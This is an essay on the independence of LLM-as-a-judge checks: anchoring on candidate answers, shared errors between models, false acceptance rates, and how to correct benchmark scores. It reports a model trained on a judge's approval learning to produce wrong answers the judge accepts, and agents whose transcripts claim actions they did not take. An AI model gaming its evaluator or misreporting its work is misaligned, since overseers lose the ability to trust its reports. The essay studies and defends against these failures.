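# Independence of evidence in checking AI answers

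## What makes a check on an AI answer independent?

Language models make mistakes, and checking every answer by hand is slow and expensive, so other language models now do much of the checking. A model used this way is called a judge model, and the practice is called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Such a check is useful to the extent that it adds information the answer did not supply. This property is called independence, and an invented example shows how a check can lose it.

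A railway ticket costs £80. Its price rises by 25 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent. One model subtracts 20 from 25, adds the resulting 5 per cent to £80, and answers £84. A judge model given the question and this working checks each step, finds the arithmetic correct, and approves the answer. When the same judge model is given only the question in a new conversation, it calculates that the price rises to £100 and then falls by a fifth to £80. The judge was therefore able to reject £84, but it checked only the arithmetic and not whether the method was right.

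Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a judge's false acceptance rate, the proportion of wrong answers it accepts, on school mathematics problems. The judge, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, solved 93 per cent of the problems when it worked alone. When Zhou showed it wrong answers and told it to recompute before judging, it accepted 72 per cent of them. These answers were unusually persuasive because they came from a model that Zhou had trained to win the judge's approval. Even before Zhou trained that model, the judge accepted about 65 per cent of its wrong answers when asked only for a verdict.

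### The parts of a check

Any check has a question, a candidate answer, some evidence about what the right answer is, a comparison of the candidate answer with that evidence, and a verdict. The candidate answer is the AI output being checked, such as a number, an essay, a program, or the record of everything an agent did. The verifier, which produces the verdict, may be a judge model, a person, or a suite of software tests.

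The verifier needs the candidate answer to make the comparison, but can usually produce the evidence without it. In the ticket case, the evidence is the calculation from 80 to 100 and back to 80, which requires only the question. For programs, a tester can write the expected output from the specification alone, although someone has to run the candidate program to find out what it does. Open-ended work may have no single right output, but the verifier can still set the standard in advance. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), judge models used the task and an opening screenshot to describe what good behaviour would look like before they read the full record of an agent's run. The judges then caught more of the failed runs, by up to 25 percentage points.

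Most judges produce their evidence with the candidate answer already in view. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the question, then the response, and then asks for step-by-step reasoning and a score from 1 to 10. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use the same order for verifiers that reason before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, reviewed the default judge configurations of eight widely used evaluation frameworks. In 24 of these configurations it would make sense for the judge to answer the question first, but none requires it. Nine tell the judge to work through the problem step by step, but with the candidate answer in the same prompt.

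Evidence is independent when its content, given the truth, does not depend on what the candidate answer says. For a given question, write E for the evidence, T for the true answer and A for the candidate answer. Independence then means

P(E | T, A) = P(E | T).

The definition requires independence only "given the truth". A sound calculation and a sound answer will usually agree because both reflect the facts, and a check is meant to find that agreement. The definition rules out any other link between them.

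A rough practical test is to replace the candidate answer, £84, with £80 or £96, gather the evidence again, and see whether it changes. This test misses one case, where two models share a habit of adding and subtracting percentages. The second model reaches £84 without seeing the first one's answer, so swapping that answer would change nothing. Still, on questions where the true answer is £80, the second model answers £84 more often when the first does too. This counts as dependence under the definition above, and it should, because agreement between two such models is weaker evidence than it seems. A short probability calculation can show how much weaker.

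### Four ways to lose independence

The ticket case is an example of exposure to the candidate answer, because the verifier saw that answer before gathering any evidence of its own. Psychologists call the resulting bias anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25 per cent after the low number and 45 per cent after the high one, even though the wheel carried no information about the answer. A worked solution is a much stronger anchor because it provides a method as well as a number.

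Unlike sycophancy, anchoring does not require any wish to please. The popular definition of sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is a model's tendency to give responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) explicitly requires the user to have expressed or implied a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of themselves. An unsigned solution to a ticket problem contains no such cue. If the user adds "I'm fairly sure it's £84", anchoring and sycophancy may both be at work, and the verdict alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Andrade and colleagues use a third term, agreement bias, for a judge model's tendency to approve flawed work, whatever its cause.

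A verifier can also lose independence by seeing someone else's verdict before forming its own. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave eight models 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, sometimes with a line in the prompt reporting an earlier score. They had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text. An independent model would give the same average score with or without the line, but seven of the eight scored lower with it. Human graders have a similar weakness, and *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* considers it safer for them to grade before seeing any machine score.

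A verifier may fail on the same questions as the model that wrote the answer if they are the same model or had similar training. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from a model in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one pair of related Llama models, on questions both got wrong, chose the same wrong option 97 per cent of the time, where random choice would give a third. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that agreement between two models looks the same whether both are right or both have made the same mistake, so a shared mistake raises no flag.

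Finally, the evidence may come from the AI that gave the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent may end its transcript by stating that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A verifier that reads only the transcript is checking the agent's account against itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap more generally, noting that a log can look complete and still be inconsistent with the files, database records or web pages it refers to. A judge that sees only the log cannot detect the inconsistency.

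A remedy for one of these problems does not fix the others. Withholding the £84 solution from a judge prevents exposure, but it doesn't help if the judge would have subtracted the percentages anyway. Switching to a judge from a different company doesn't help if its only evidence is the agent's own transcript.

### Choosing a test and influencing its result

Seeing the candidate answer first does not always harm a check. It can help when the candidate influences which question the verifier asks but not how that question is answered. Suppose a verifier reads the £84 solution, notices that it subtracts one percentage from another, and asks whether the 20 per cent comes off £80 or £100. The solution prompted this narrower question, but the answer comes from the problem, where the fare was £100 when the cut came. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) builds a method on this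 effect, with the idea that testing a wrong candidate against the problem reveals the constraints it violates, including ones that a model working from scratch might overlook. The argument relies on checking an answer being easier for a model than producing one, which is truer of some problems than others.

A check is not independent if the candidate answer influences its result. For example, a verifier recalculating a fare may subtract 20 from 25 because the answer does. Or, when checking whether a source supports a claim, it may read support into a passage where someone who had not seen the claim would find none.

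Gozel describes a case in which a judge looked at the right part of a program but reached the wrong verdict. The task was to write a program that merges intervals of numbers when they touch. One candidate program also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, picked out the faulty line and correctly described what it did, but cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Exposure is probably not the whole explanation, because the same model succeeded only once in three attempts at writing the program itself, and its own versions showed variants of the same misconception.

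Zhou's experiment separates the two kinds of influence more cleanly. In one condition the judge could see the candidate answer but had to write down its own answer before comparing them. The rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 72 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Hiding the candidate answer gave about the same rate. Seeing the candidate therefore mattered little on these problems, as long as the judge committed to its own answer before using it. I would not assume that this holds everywhere. A language model's output can respond to anything in its prompt, so a visible answer could still influence the one the judge commits to, though it hardly did on Zhou's 128 audit problems. A blind check prevents this by design, because the verifier gathers its evidence before seeing the candidate answer and compares afterwards.

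Choosing a test after reading the answer is harmless only if the test could have contradicted the answer. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes, can affect which tests get run as well as how their results are interpreted. A biased choice of tests can produce accurate results that are no use. For example, someone who checks £84 by dividing it by 80 gets 1.05, which matches the 5 per cent rise the solution claims. The division is correct, but it could never have exposed the error. The tests visible to the search in Gozel's interval task had the same defect, because they contained no input on which the correct and faulty programs gave different outputs.

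The same distinction applies to tool-using judges, which can run code, query databases or inspect files before reaching a verdict. In You and colleagues' formal description, such a judge starts with the candidate answer in its working state and chooses each action based on that state. This may be fine for choosing actions, since a query for the flight reservation returns the same rows whatever the agent claimed. But the judge still sees the candidate answer when it decides which query to run and what the rows mean.

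### What judge models do, and what a false acceptance costs

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judging tasks by whether the judge sees one candidate or several, and by whether it returns a score, a ranking or a selection. Scoring one answer at a time is the most common protocol. Developers use the scores to compare models or to decide which outputs to accept. False acceptances raise the weaker model's pass rate most, because it gives more wrong answers. If a judge accepts 95 per cent of correct answers (its true acceptance rate) and 70 per cent of wrong ones, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time passes on 90 per cent of questions. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time passes on 80 per cent, so a 40-point gap in accuracy becomes a 10-point gap in pass rate.

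When the judge compares two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, the same weakness appears as a preference for a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one. If both are wrong, the judge may still name a winner. Grading against a reference answer, prepared by an expert or by the judge itself, adds evidence from outside the candidate answer and often helps. But 13 of the 24 configurations in Gozel's survey only place the reference beside the candidate answer and leave the judge to decide how much any difference matters.

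The problem gets much worse when a judge's verdicts are used as rewards. In Zhou's main experiment, a model was trained on a judge's approval of its own answers. During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent. The model had learned to produce more of the wrong answers that the judge would accept. Repeatedly picking the best-scoring outputs can have the same effect without training. In Gozel's two runs of the interval task, 90 and 93 of 96 candidate programs scored well but failed tests hidden from the search. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will perform when answers are optimised for its approval. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a stricter condition for using a model as the checker in its protocol. The chance of passing a false claim must stay bounded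 whatever strategy the answer's author uses.

Judges also review the work of agents, where the answer may be a long series of clicks, commands and screenshots. Andrade and colleagues tested judge models on web browsing, desktop software and robot control. The judges approved flawed runs and wrote reasoning to justify the approval, and in the worst cases they detected only half the failures. One of these judges had recognised over 90 per cent of the successful runs, so it would have looked strong to anyone who checked only that figure. Some developers use such verdicts to choose which runs an agent should learn from, so every failure the judge misses becomes a training example.

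## How much is a dependent check worth, and how can the loss be measured?

The full condition for independence adds the question, Q, to the evidence E, the true answer T and the candidate answer A:

P(E | Q, T, A) = P(E | Q, T).

This condition rules out both the influence of seeing the answer and errors that the verifier shares with the model it is checking. A verifier can satisfy it and still be useless, for example by tossing a coin.

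When models share errors, it matters what Q includes. Suppose Q is the exact wording of the ticket problem, and two models answer £84 every time they see it. Because neither answer varies, knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and the equation holds trivially. But someone relying on the check doesn't know in advance which questions will mislead the models, so Q should include only what that person can see, such as the subject and apparent difficulty. Across percentage problems in general, one model's mistake does help predict the other's, and the equation fails. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, uses a separate variable for what the person can't see, a "blind spot" that marks the inputs on which a family of models systematically struggles.

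### What an acceptance is worth

Most verifiers hand over a verdict and keep their evidence to themselves, so the cost of dependence has to be read from how often they accept. Let c be the share of candidate answers that are correct, t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. A share ct of all answers is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − c)f is wrong and accepted. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an accepted answer is right:

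P(correct | accepted) = ct / (ct + (1 − c)f).

If a verifier with a true acceptance rate of 0.9 checks 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct, it accepts 630 of the correct ones. With a false acceptance rate of 0.2, it also accepts 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so 91 per cent of the 690 answers it accepts are correct. If exposure raises the same verifier's false acceptance rate to 0.6, it accepts 180 wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are correct drops to 78 per cent.

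The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any check, the odds that an answer is correct are 7 to 3, and an acceptance multiplies them by t/f, which is 4.5 for the first verifier and 1.5 for the exposed one. When t equals f, the factor is 1, so acceptance provides no evidence and 70 per cent of accepted answers are correct, the same share as before the check. This happens whether a verifier approves every answer or a random 30 per cent of them.

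Exposure may also lead a verifier to accept more correct answers, but this can't make up for much of the loss. The true acceptance rate cannot exceed 1, so the factor cannot exceed 1/f. With f at 0.6, even a verifier that accepted every correct answer would raise the chance that an accepted answer is correct to only 80 per cent. Brilliant expresses the same limit in bits of information. Acceptance by a verifier that accepts 99 per cent of wrong answers supplies at most 0.014 bits, which would raise a 70 per cent chance to about 70.2 per cent.

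Rejections from a lenient verifier can be worth more than its approvals. If exposure pushes the true acceptance rate to 0.98 and the false acceptance rate to 0.6, the verifier rejects 14 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, so about 90 per cent of its rejections are justified. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used this with 14 judge models checking feedback on students' faulty Python programs. A majority vote caught only 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected raised this to 30.9 per cent, which is still poor.

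### Adding a second verifier

Suppose a second verifier has the same rates as the first, 0.9 and 0.2, and an answer passes only if both accept it. The value of the second check depends on whether the second verifier judges independently of the first. In the middle row of the table, it repeats the first verdict a random half of the time and judges independently otherwise.

| Second verifier | Correct answers passed, of 700 | Wrong answers passed, of 300 | Passed answers that are correct |
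|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 567 | 12 | 98% |
| Copies half the time | about 599 | 36 | 94% |
| Always copies | 630 | 60 | 91% |

In the middle row, the first verifier accepts 60 wrong answers. The second accepts 30 of them by copying the first. It checks the other 30 independently and accepts a fifth of those, or 6, for a total of 36.

All three versions of the second verifier have a false acceptance rate of 0.2 and a true acceptance rate of 0.9 when tested alone, so a team cannot distinguish them by testing each one separately. It has to measure what share of the wrong answers accepted by the first verifier are also accepted by the second. That share is 20 per cent for the independent verifier, 60 per cent for the half-copier and 100 per cent for the full copier. In practice, the benefit of adding a second model, which Lu and colleagues measure as verifier gain, depends on how similar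 the two models' errors are.

Verifiers' errors can overlap even when neither sees the other's verdict. Suppose half the wrong answers are to easy questions and half to hard ones, and each verifier accepts 5 per cent of the easy half and 35 per cent of the hard half. Each still accepts 20 per cent overall, but 6.25 per cent of the wrong answers are accepted by both, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent. In the extreme case, every verifier of this type accepts the same fifth of the wrong answers and rejects the rest. The second verifier then passes the same 60 wrong answers as a copier would.

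The same arithmetic applies to asking one judge repeatedly. Treating five acceptances as independent would put the probability that the answer is right at 99.98 per cent. If the judge has a fixed blind spot and simply repeats its verdict, the probability is still 91 per cent. Brilliant proves more generally that, under his assumptions, any number of acceptances gives no more information about correctness than the blind spot itself does. His main assumption is that, given the answer and the blind spot, the verifier's score contains no further information about the truth. This is a strong assumption, which a verifier that runs a program or consults a database will usually violate.

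When every verifier must agree, independence also leads to more correct answers being rejected. The independent second verifier rejects 63 correct answers that the first had accepted, while the copier rejects none. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* builds this trade-off into its protocol, since every extra check that might stop a false claim might also stop a true one.

### What happens to a benchmark score

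When developers use a judge to score a whole system, they usually report the share of answers it accepts, which is ct + (1 − c)f. If a system is right 60 per cent of the time and the judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, correct answers contribute 54 points and wrong ones 4, for a score of 58 per cent. If exposure raises the false acceptance rate f to 0.5, wrong answers contribute 20 points and the score rises to 74 per cent, even though the system hasn't changed.

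In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that a judge's errors make raw scores too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. The crossover is at a true accuracy of f / (f + 1 − t), which is 50 per cent for the judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. For the exposed judge it is 83 per cent, so any system less accurate than that looks better than it is.

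The same formula explains why a lenient judge narrows the measured gap between two systems. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by t − f, known as Youden's J. A real improvement of 10 points appears as 8 points under the first judge and 4 under the exposed one, where it is much harder to distinguish from random variation.

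If a team knows both rates, it can undo the distortion by solving for c:

true accuracy = (observed acceptance − f) / (t − f).

For the two judges this gives (58 − 10)/80 and (74 − 50)/40, both 60 per cent. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for disease screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models, with the two rates estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled as correct or incorrect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to correct GPT-5.4's sorting of 65,704 pairs as similar or not similar, with rates estimated from 164 labelled pairs. The model had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so t − f was 0.84, well above zero.

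The rates must come from the same procedure as the score. Suppose a team measured its judge blind, found a false acceptance rate of 0.1, and then applied the formula to the exposed score of 74. It would report a corrected accuracy of 80 per cent, which is further from the truth than the raw score.

### When the correction breaks down

The formula fails when t equals f, because it then divides by zero. This happens, for example, when a judge accepts everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a version of this problem with agents that handle customers' transactions, where the judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate could be almost anything, and only human labels can narrow it down.

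A small but real gap between the rates causes a different problem, because dividing by t − f also magnifies any error in the measurements. If the 60 per cent system is tested with a very large test set and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±5 points for the independent judge, with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and about ±13 points for the exposed judge. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers by hand, with no judge, would give about ±7 points. In this example, using the independent judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, while using the exposed judge gives a less precise one.

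The correction also assumes that the judge's acceptance of an answer depends only on whether the answer is right, not on which system wrote it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large judged the answers. Correcting both models with one shared pair of rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of roughly 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge's t − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A method that starts from each model's own human labels and refines the estimate with the judge's scores correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

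This assumption is especially doubtful for an exposed judge, which may accept wrong answers more often when they are persuasive. In Zhou's training run, the pass rate reached 94 per cent when only about 20 per cent of the answers were correct. If the judge accepted every correct answer, its false acceptance rate must have risen from 65 to about 93 per cent. A team still relying on the 65 per cent it had measured before training would have calculated that 83 per cent of the answers were correct.

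When labels are scarce, some methods estimate the accuracy and the judge's rates together. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the rates to a plausible range taken from the human labels. This makes the estimates less erratic, and on real datasets it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, or about 30 per cent when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. But their analysis shows that fixing the assumed rates at wrong values causes a bias that remains however much data is collected.

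They also find that how common failures are determines which rate matters most. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 88 per cent of all answers. Overstating the true acceptance rate by two points lowers the corrected figure from 95 to about 90 per cent, while the same error in the false acceptance rate changes it by less than half a point. Someone scoring a very reliable system therefore needs to know precisely how often the judge rejects good answers, though the false acceptance rate is still needed to decide whether to trust a particular acceptance.

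### A two-arm test

Any team can measure the effect of exposure on its own judge by giving it the same items with and without the exposure. The items are candidate answers that the team already knows to be right or wrong, and many must be wrong. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only about 100 mistakes in 2,000 answers, so it makes sense to collect mistakes deliberately. This doesn't distort the two rates, because one is calculated only from wrong answers and the other only from correct ones. Real errors from the system under test are better than crude planted ones, which the judge may catch too easily.

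In the exposed arm, the judge receives the question and the candidate answer and gives its usual verdict. In the blind arm, it receives only the question and writes its own answer, which the team then compares with the candidate, by a fixed rule where possible. The model, its settings and the amount of reasoning allowed should be the same in both arms. Otherwise the blind arm may do better just because the judge does more work there. Kapetanovic and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared prompts with no added information, with neutral information and with an earlier label. The label prompt differed from the neutral one in more than the label, so the comparison couldn't isolate the label's effect.

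Each item needs several runs in each arm, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, set to zero. The verdicts still flipped, at rates from 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that a majority vote needed 11 runs to reliably match the verdict from 50. That study used only 29 tasks and two older OpenAI models, at a higher temperature and on pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality, so a clear right-or-wrong question probably needs fewer than 11.

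The repeats measure the noise, which is how often verdicts change within one arm. A higher rate of change between the arms suggests that exposure had an effect, and the direction of the changes helps to confirm it. If exposure made no difference, an item would be as likely to change from rejection to acceptance as from acceptance to rejection. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) applies this idea to judges that read corrupted text. It takes each judge's verdict on the clean text as the baseline, separates the changes by direction and uses a binomial test to check for a departure from an even split.

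Here is an invented result for 200 wrong and 200 correct answers, using the majority verdict in each arm.

| Blind verdict, then exposed verdict | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | 36 | 176 |
| Reject, accept | 84 | 14 |
| Accept, reject | 4 | 4 |
| Reject, reject | 76 | 6 |

The false acceptance rate rises from 20 per cent in the blind arm to 60 per cent in the exposed arm, while the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Among the wrong answers, 84 verdicts changed towards acceptance and 4 away from it, a split very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the correct answers, 14 changed towards acceptance and 4 away from it. This is weaker evidence, since a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. In all, exposure made 88 right verdicts wrong and 18 wrong verdicts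 right. Reporting only the net change would hide those 18 corrections, and experiments with real judges find changes in both directions.

A low error rate in the blind arm is good news, but similar rates in the two arms don't show that a judge is independent. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model in a new conversation whether its own answer was correct. The models accepted 71 per cent of the wrong answers. When they answered again without seeing the earlier answer, they repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79 per cent of cases. A blind check that compared the two answers would have done no better than the exposed check. The two-arm test measures the harm from exposure, so it misses mistakes that the judge makes in both arms. Those mistakes are counted in the blind false acceptance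 rate.

### Why accuracy and human agreement can hide the bias

Overall accuracy gives most weight to whichever type of answer is more common, correct or wrong. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, the rates from the invented test imply that the blind judge gives the correct verdict on 89.5 per cent of answers and the exposed judge on about 92 per cent. Exposure looks like an improvement because the exposed judge accepts slightly more of the many correct answers, which outweighs missing most of the few wrong ones. If the system is right 70 per cent of the time, the blind judge is more accurate, at 87 per cent against 78.5 per cent for the exposed judge.

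Jain and colleagues found this problem in real judges. Most of their 14 models accepted more than 96 per cent of valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of invalid feedback, and only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted 96 per cent of the valid feedback and caught 25 per cent of the invalid feedback would match the human labels on about 91 per cent of these items, which is less than the 92.5 per cent it would match by approving everything unread.

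Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on correct and on wrong answers, because it doesn't change with the proportion of answers that are correct. In one of their cases, 8.3 per cent of the responses broke a safety rule. A judge that caught 57 per cent of the violations had higher plain accuracy than one that caught 76 per cent, but lower balanced accuracy. The measure suits their purpose of comparing systems, but it doesn't show whether a judge errs more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. A judge that accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 35 per cent of wrong ones has the same balanced accuracy as a judge that accepts 65 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If 70 per cent of all answers are correct, 86 per cent of the answers the first judge accepts are correct, compared with 97 per cent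 for the second.

Agreement with human graders also depends on the mix of answers. It measures whether the judge and the human give the same grade, and the human may be wrong. If people graded the answers after reading them, a persuasive mistake could fool both the person and the judge. A less biased judge would then agree with the human labels less often.

Reliability statistics that need no correct labels can't reveal the bias either. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for correct marks. Yet the judge credited 10.4 per cent of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1 per cent of those present. Repeating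 the judgments wouldn't have revealed this leniency, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the most consistent of the four judges in Ayyagari's experiment.

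## Do judge models accept wrong answers that they could refute on their own?

In an early experiment on mathematics, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers that it could have refuted on its own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked it to compare two weaker models' answers to each of ten questions. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. GPT-4 called a wrong answer right in 14 of the 20 trials. In one example from the paper, it misjudged answers to an elementary problem that it solved correctly when the researchers asked it separately.

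They then tried two ways of making GPT-4 solve the problem before grading.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Candidate answers in view while it solved? | Failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the answers | No solving required | 14 |
| Solve the problem, then compare, in one prompt | Yes | 6 |
| Solve the problem in a separate prompt, then compare with that solution as a reference | No | 3 |

GPT-4 could see the candidate answers in both conditions, so the drop from 14 failures to 6 shows the effect of the extra work. Seeing the answers still seems to have done some harm, because GPT-4's own solution often contained exactly the same mistake as an answer it was judging. In the last condition, reference-guided grading, the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate answers, then compares them with its solution, which serves as the reference. The three remaining failures could therefore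 come from a wrong reference or a poor comparison.

The sample is too small to say how much exposure matters. A gap at least as wide as 6 against 3 would arise by chance about 45 per cent of the time even if the 20 trials in each condition were independent, and they were not, because each question appeared twice. The drop from 14 to 3 is much harder to explain by chance, but it combines the benefit of solving the problem with the benefit of solving it blind.

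### Could the judge have solved the problem?

A judge's acceptance of a wrong answer can be attributed to seeing that answer only if the judge would otherwise have found the right one. In a proper test, the judge therefore solves each question in a new conversation with no candidate answer, and researchers then examine its verdicts on the questions it solved.

One cold attempt per question isn't enough for a fair baseline, so researchers need several. Suppose a judge has a 70 per cent chance of solving each question. If a researcher keeps only the questions it solved on one cold attempt, the judge will still fail 30 per cent of them on a second. A 30 per cent error rate on those questions after exposure would then be no evidence of harm.

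Average scores can also be informative when questions have a single right answer. A judge could check each candidate answer by solving the question without looking at the candidate, then accepting only an exact match. Its verdict would be right on every question it solved, and on any question where it and the candidate gave different wrong answers. A judge that solves 80 per cent of questions should therefore be able to verify answers with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If its verdicts are less accurate than that, it would do better to solve each question before looking at the candidate.

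*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, finds that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice reasoning, program synthesis and problems with several steps. The gap is especially striking for multiple choice, because guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no verdict but only 25 per cent on a question with four options. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise right. A model could check an answer by solving the task itself and comparing the results, but this works less well for programs, because two correct programs can look quite different.

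Zhou uses the same reasoning to set a ceiling on false acceptances. A judge that solves cold and demands an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate f therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on the questions where the candidate is wrong:

f ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the share of those questions that the judge solves.

Missing knowledge explains very little of why the judge in Zhou's experiment accepted wrong answers to school arithmetic problems. The judge had solved 93 per cent of the problems on its own. Even if all the problems it failed were among the roughly 80 per cent with wrong candidate answers, they would make up only about 9 per cent of that group. The judge accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers, so at least 63 percentage points of that rate came from problems it could solve. When it had to write down its own answer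 first, that answer was correct 97 per cent of the time.

### How much of the failure is missing knowledge?

On harder questions, missing knowledge explains much more. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Six models answered every question, and human experts graded the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if any part was wrong. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the study could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

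The judges graded each response with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with an expert's answer as the reference. The table gives their agreement with the human grades as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Expert answer | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Expert answer |
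|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed much less with the experts on questions the judges themselves had answered wrongly. Giving them an expert's answer restored most of the lost agreement, so these judges could usually recognise a wrong response when they had a correct one to compare it with. With an expert reference, even the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one.

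The columns for questions that the judges had answered correctly better show the effect of seeing the response. If seeing it had stopped a judge from using what it knew, giving the judge its own correct answer should have helped. When the judges graded single responses, agreement rose slightly for three and fell slightly for two, all within the margins of error. When they chose between a correct and an incorrect response, having their own answer raised agreement for all five, for example from 0.78 to 0.86 for GPT-4o and from 0.67 to 0.88 for Phi 4.

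This is weaker evidence of harm from exposure than Zhou's. One possible reason is that Zhou's judge had to base its verdict on whether the two answers matched, while these judges could see their own answer and still give it little weight. The grading was also stricter. A model may know the right total in a lease calculation and still miss an accounting error earlier in the answer it is grading, which would explain why the experts' full solutions helped even on questions the judges had answered correctly. The split between right and wrong uses only one answer per model per question, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky.

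Comparisons across many models also suggest that knowledge matters. Lu and colleagues found that models with higher solving accuracy tended to be more accurate verifiers across their nine benchmarks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 models, but its strength varied with the difficulty of the problem. Verifiers were better at recognising correct answers on easy problems, and better at catching the errors of weak models than those of strong ones. These correlations show that better solvers are usually better judges, but they don't show whether a particular judge used what it knew on a particular question. The medical image experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closer to showing this, since most of the models' errors there recurred without exposure.

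### Reference answers can mislead too

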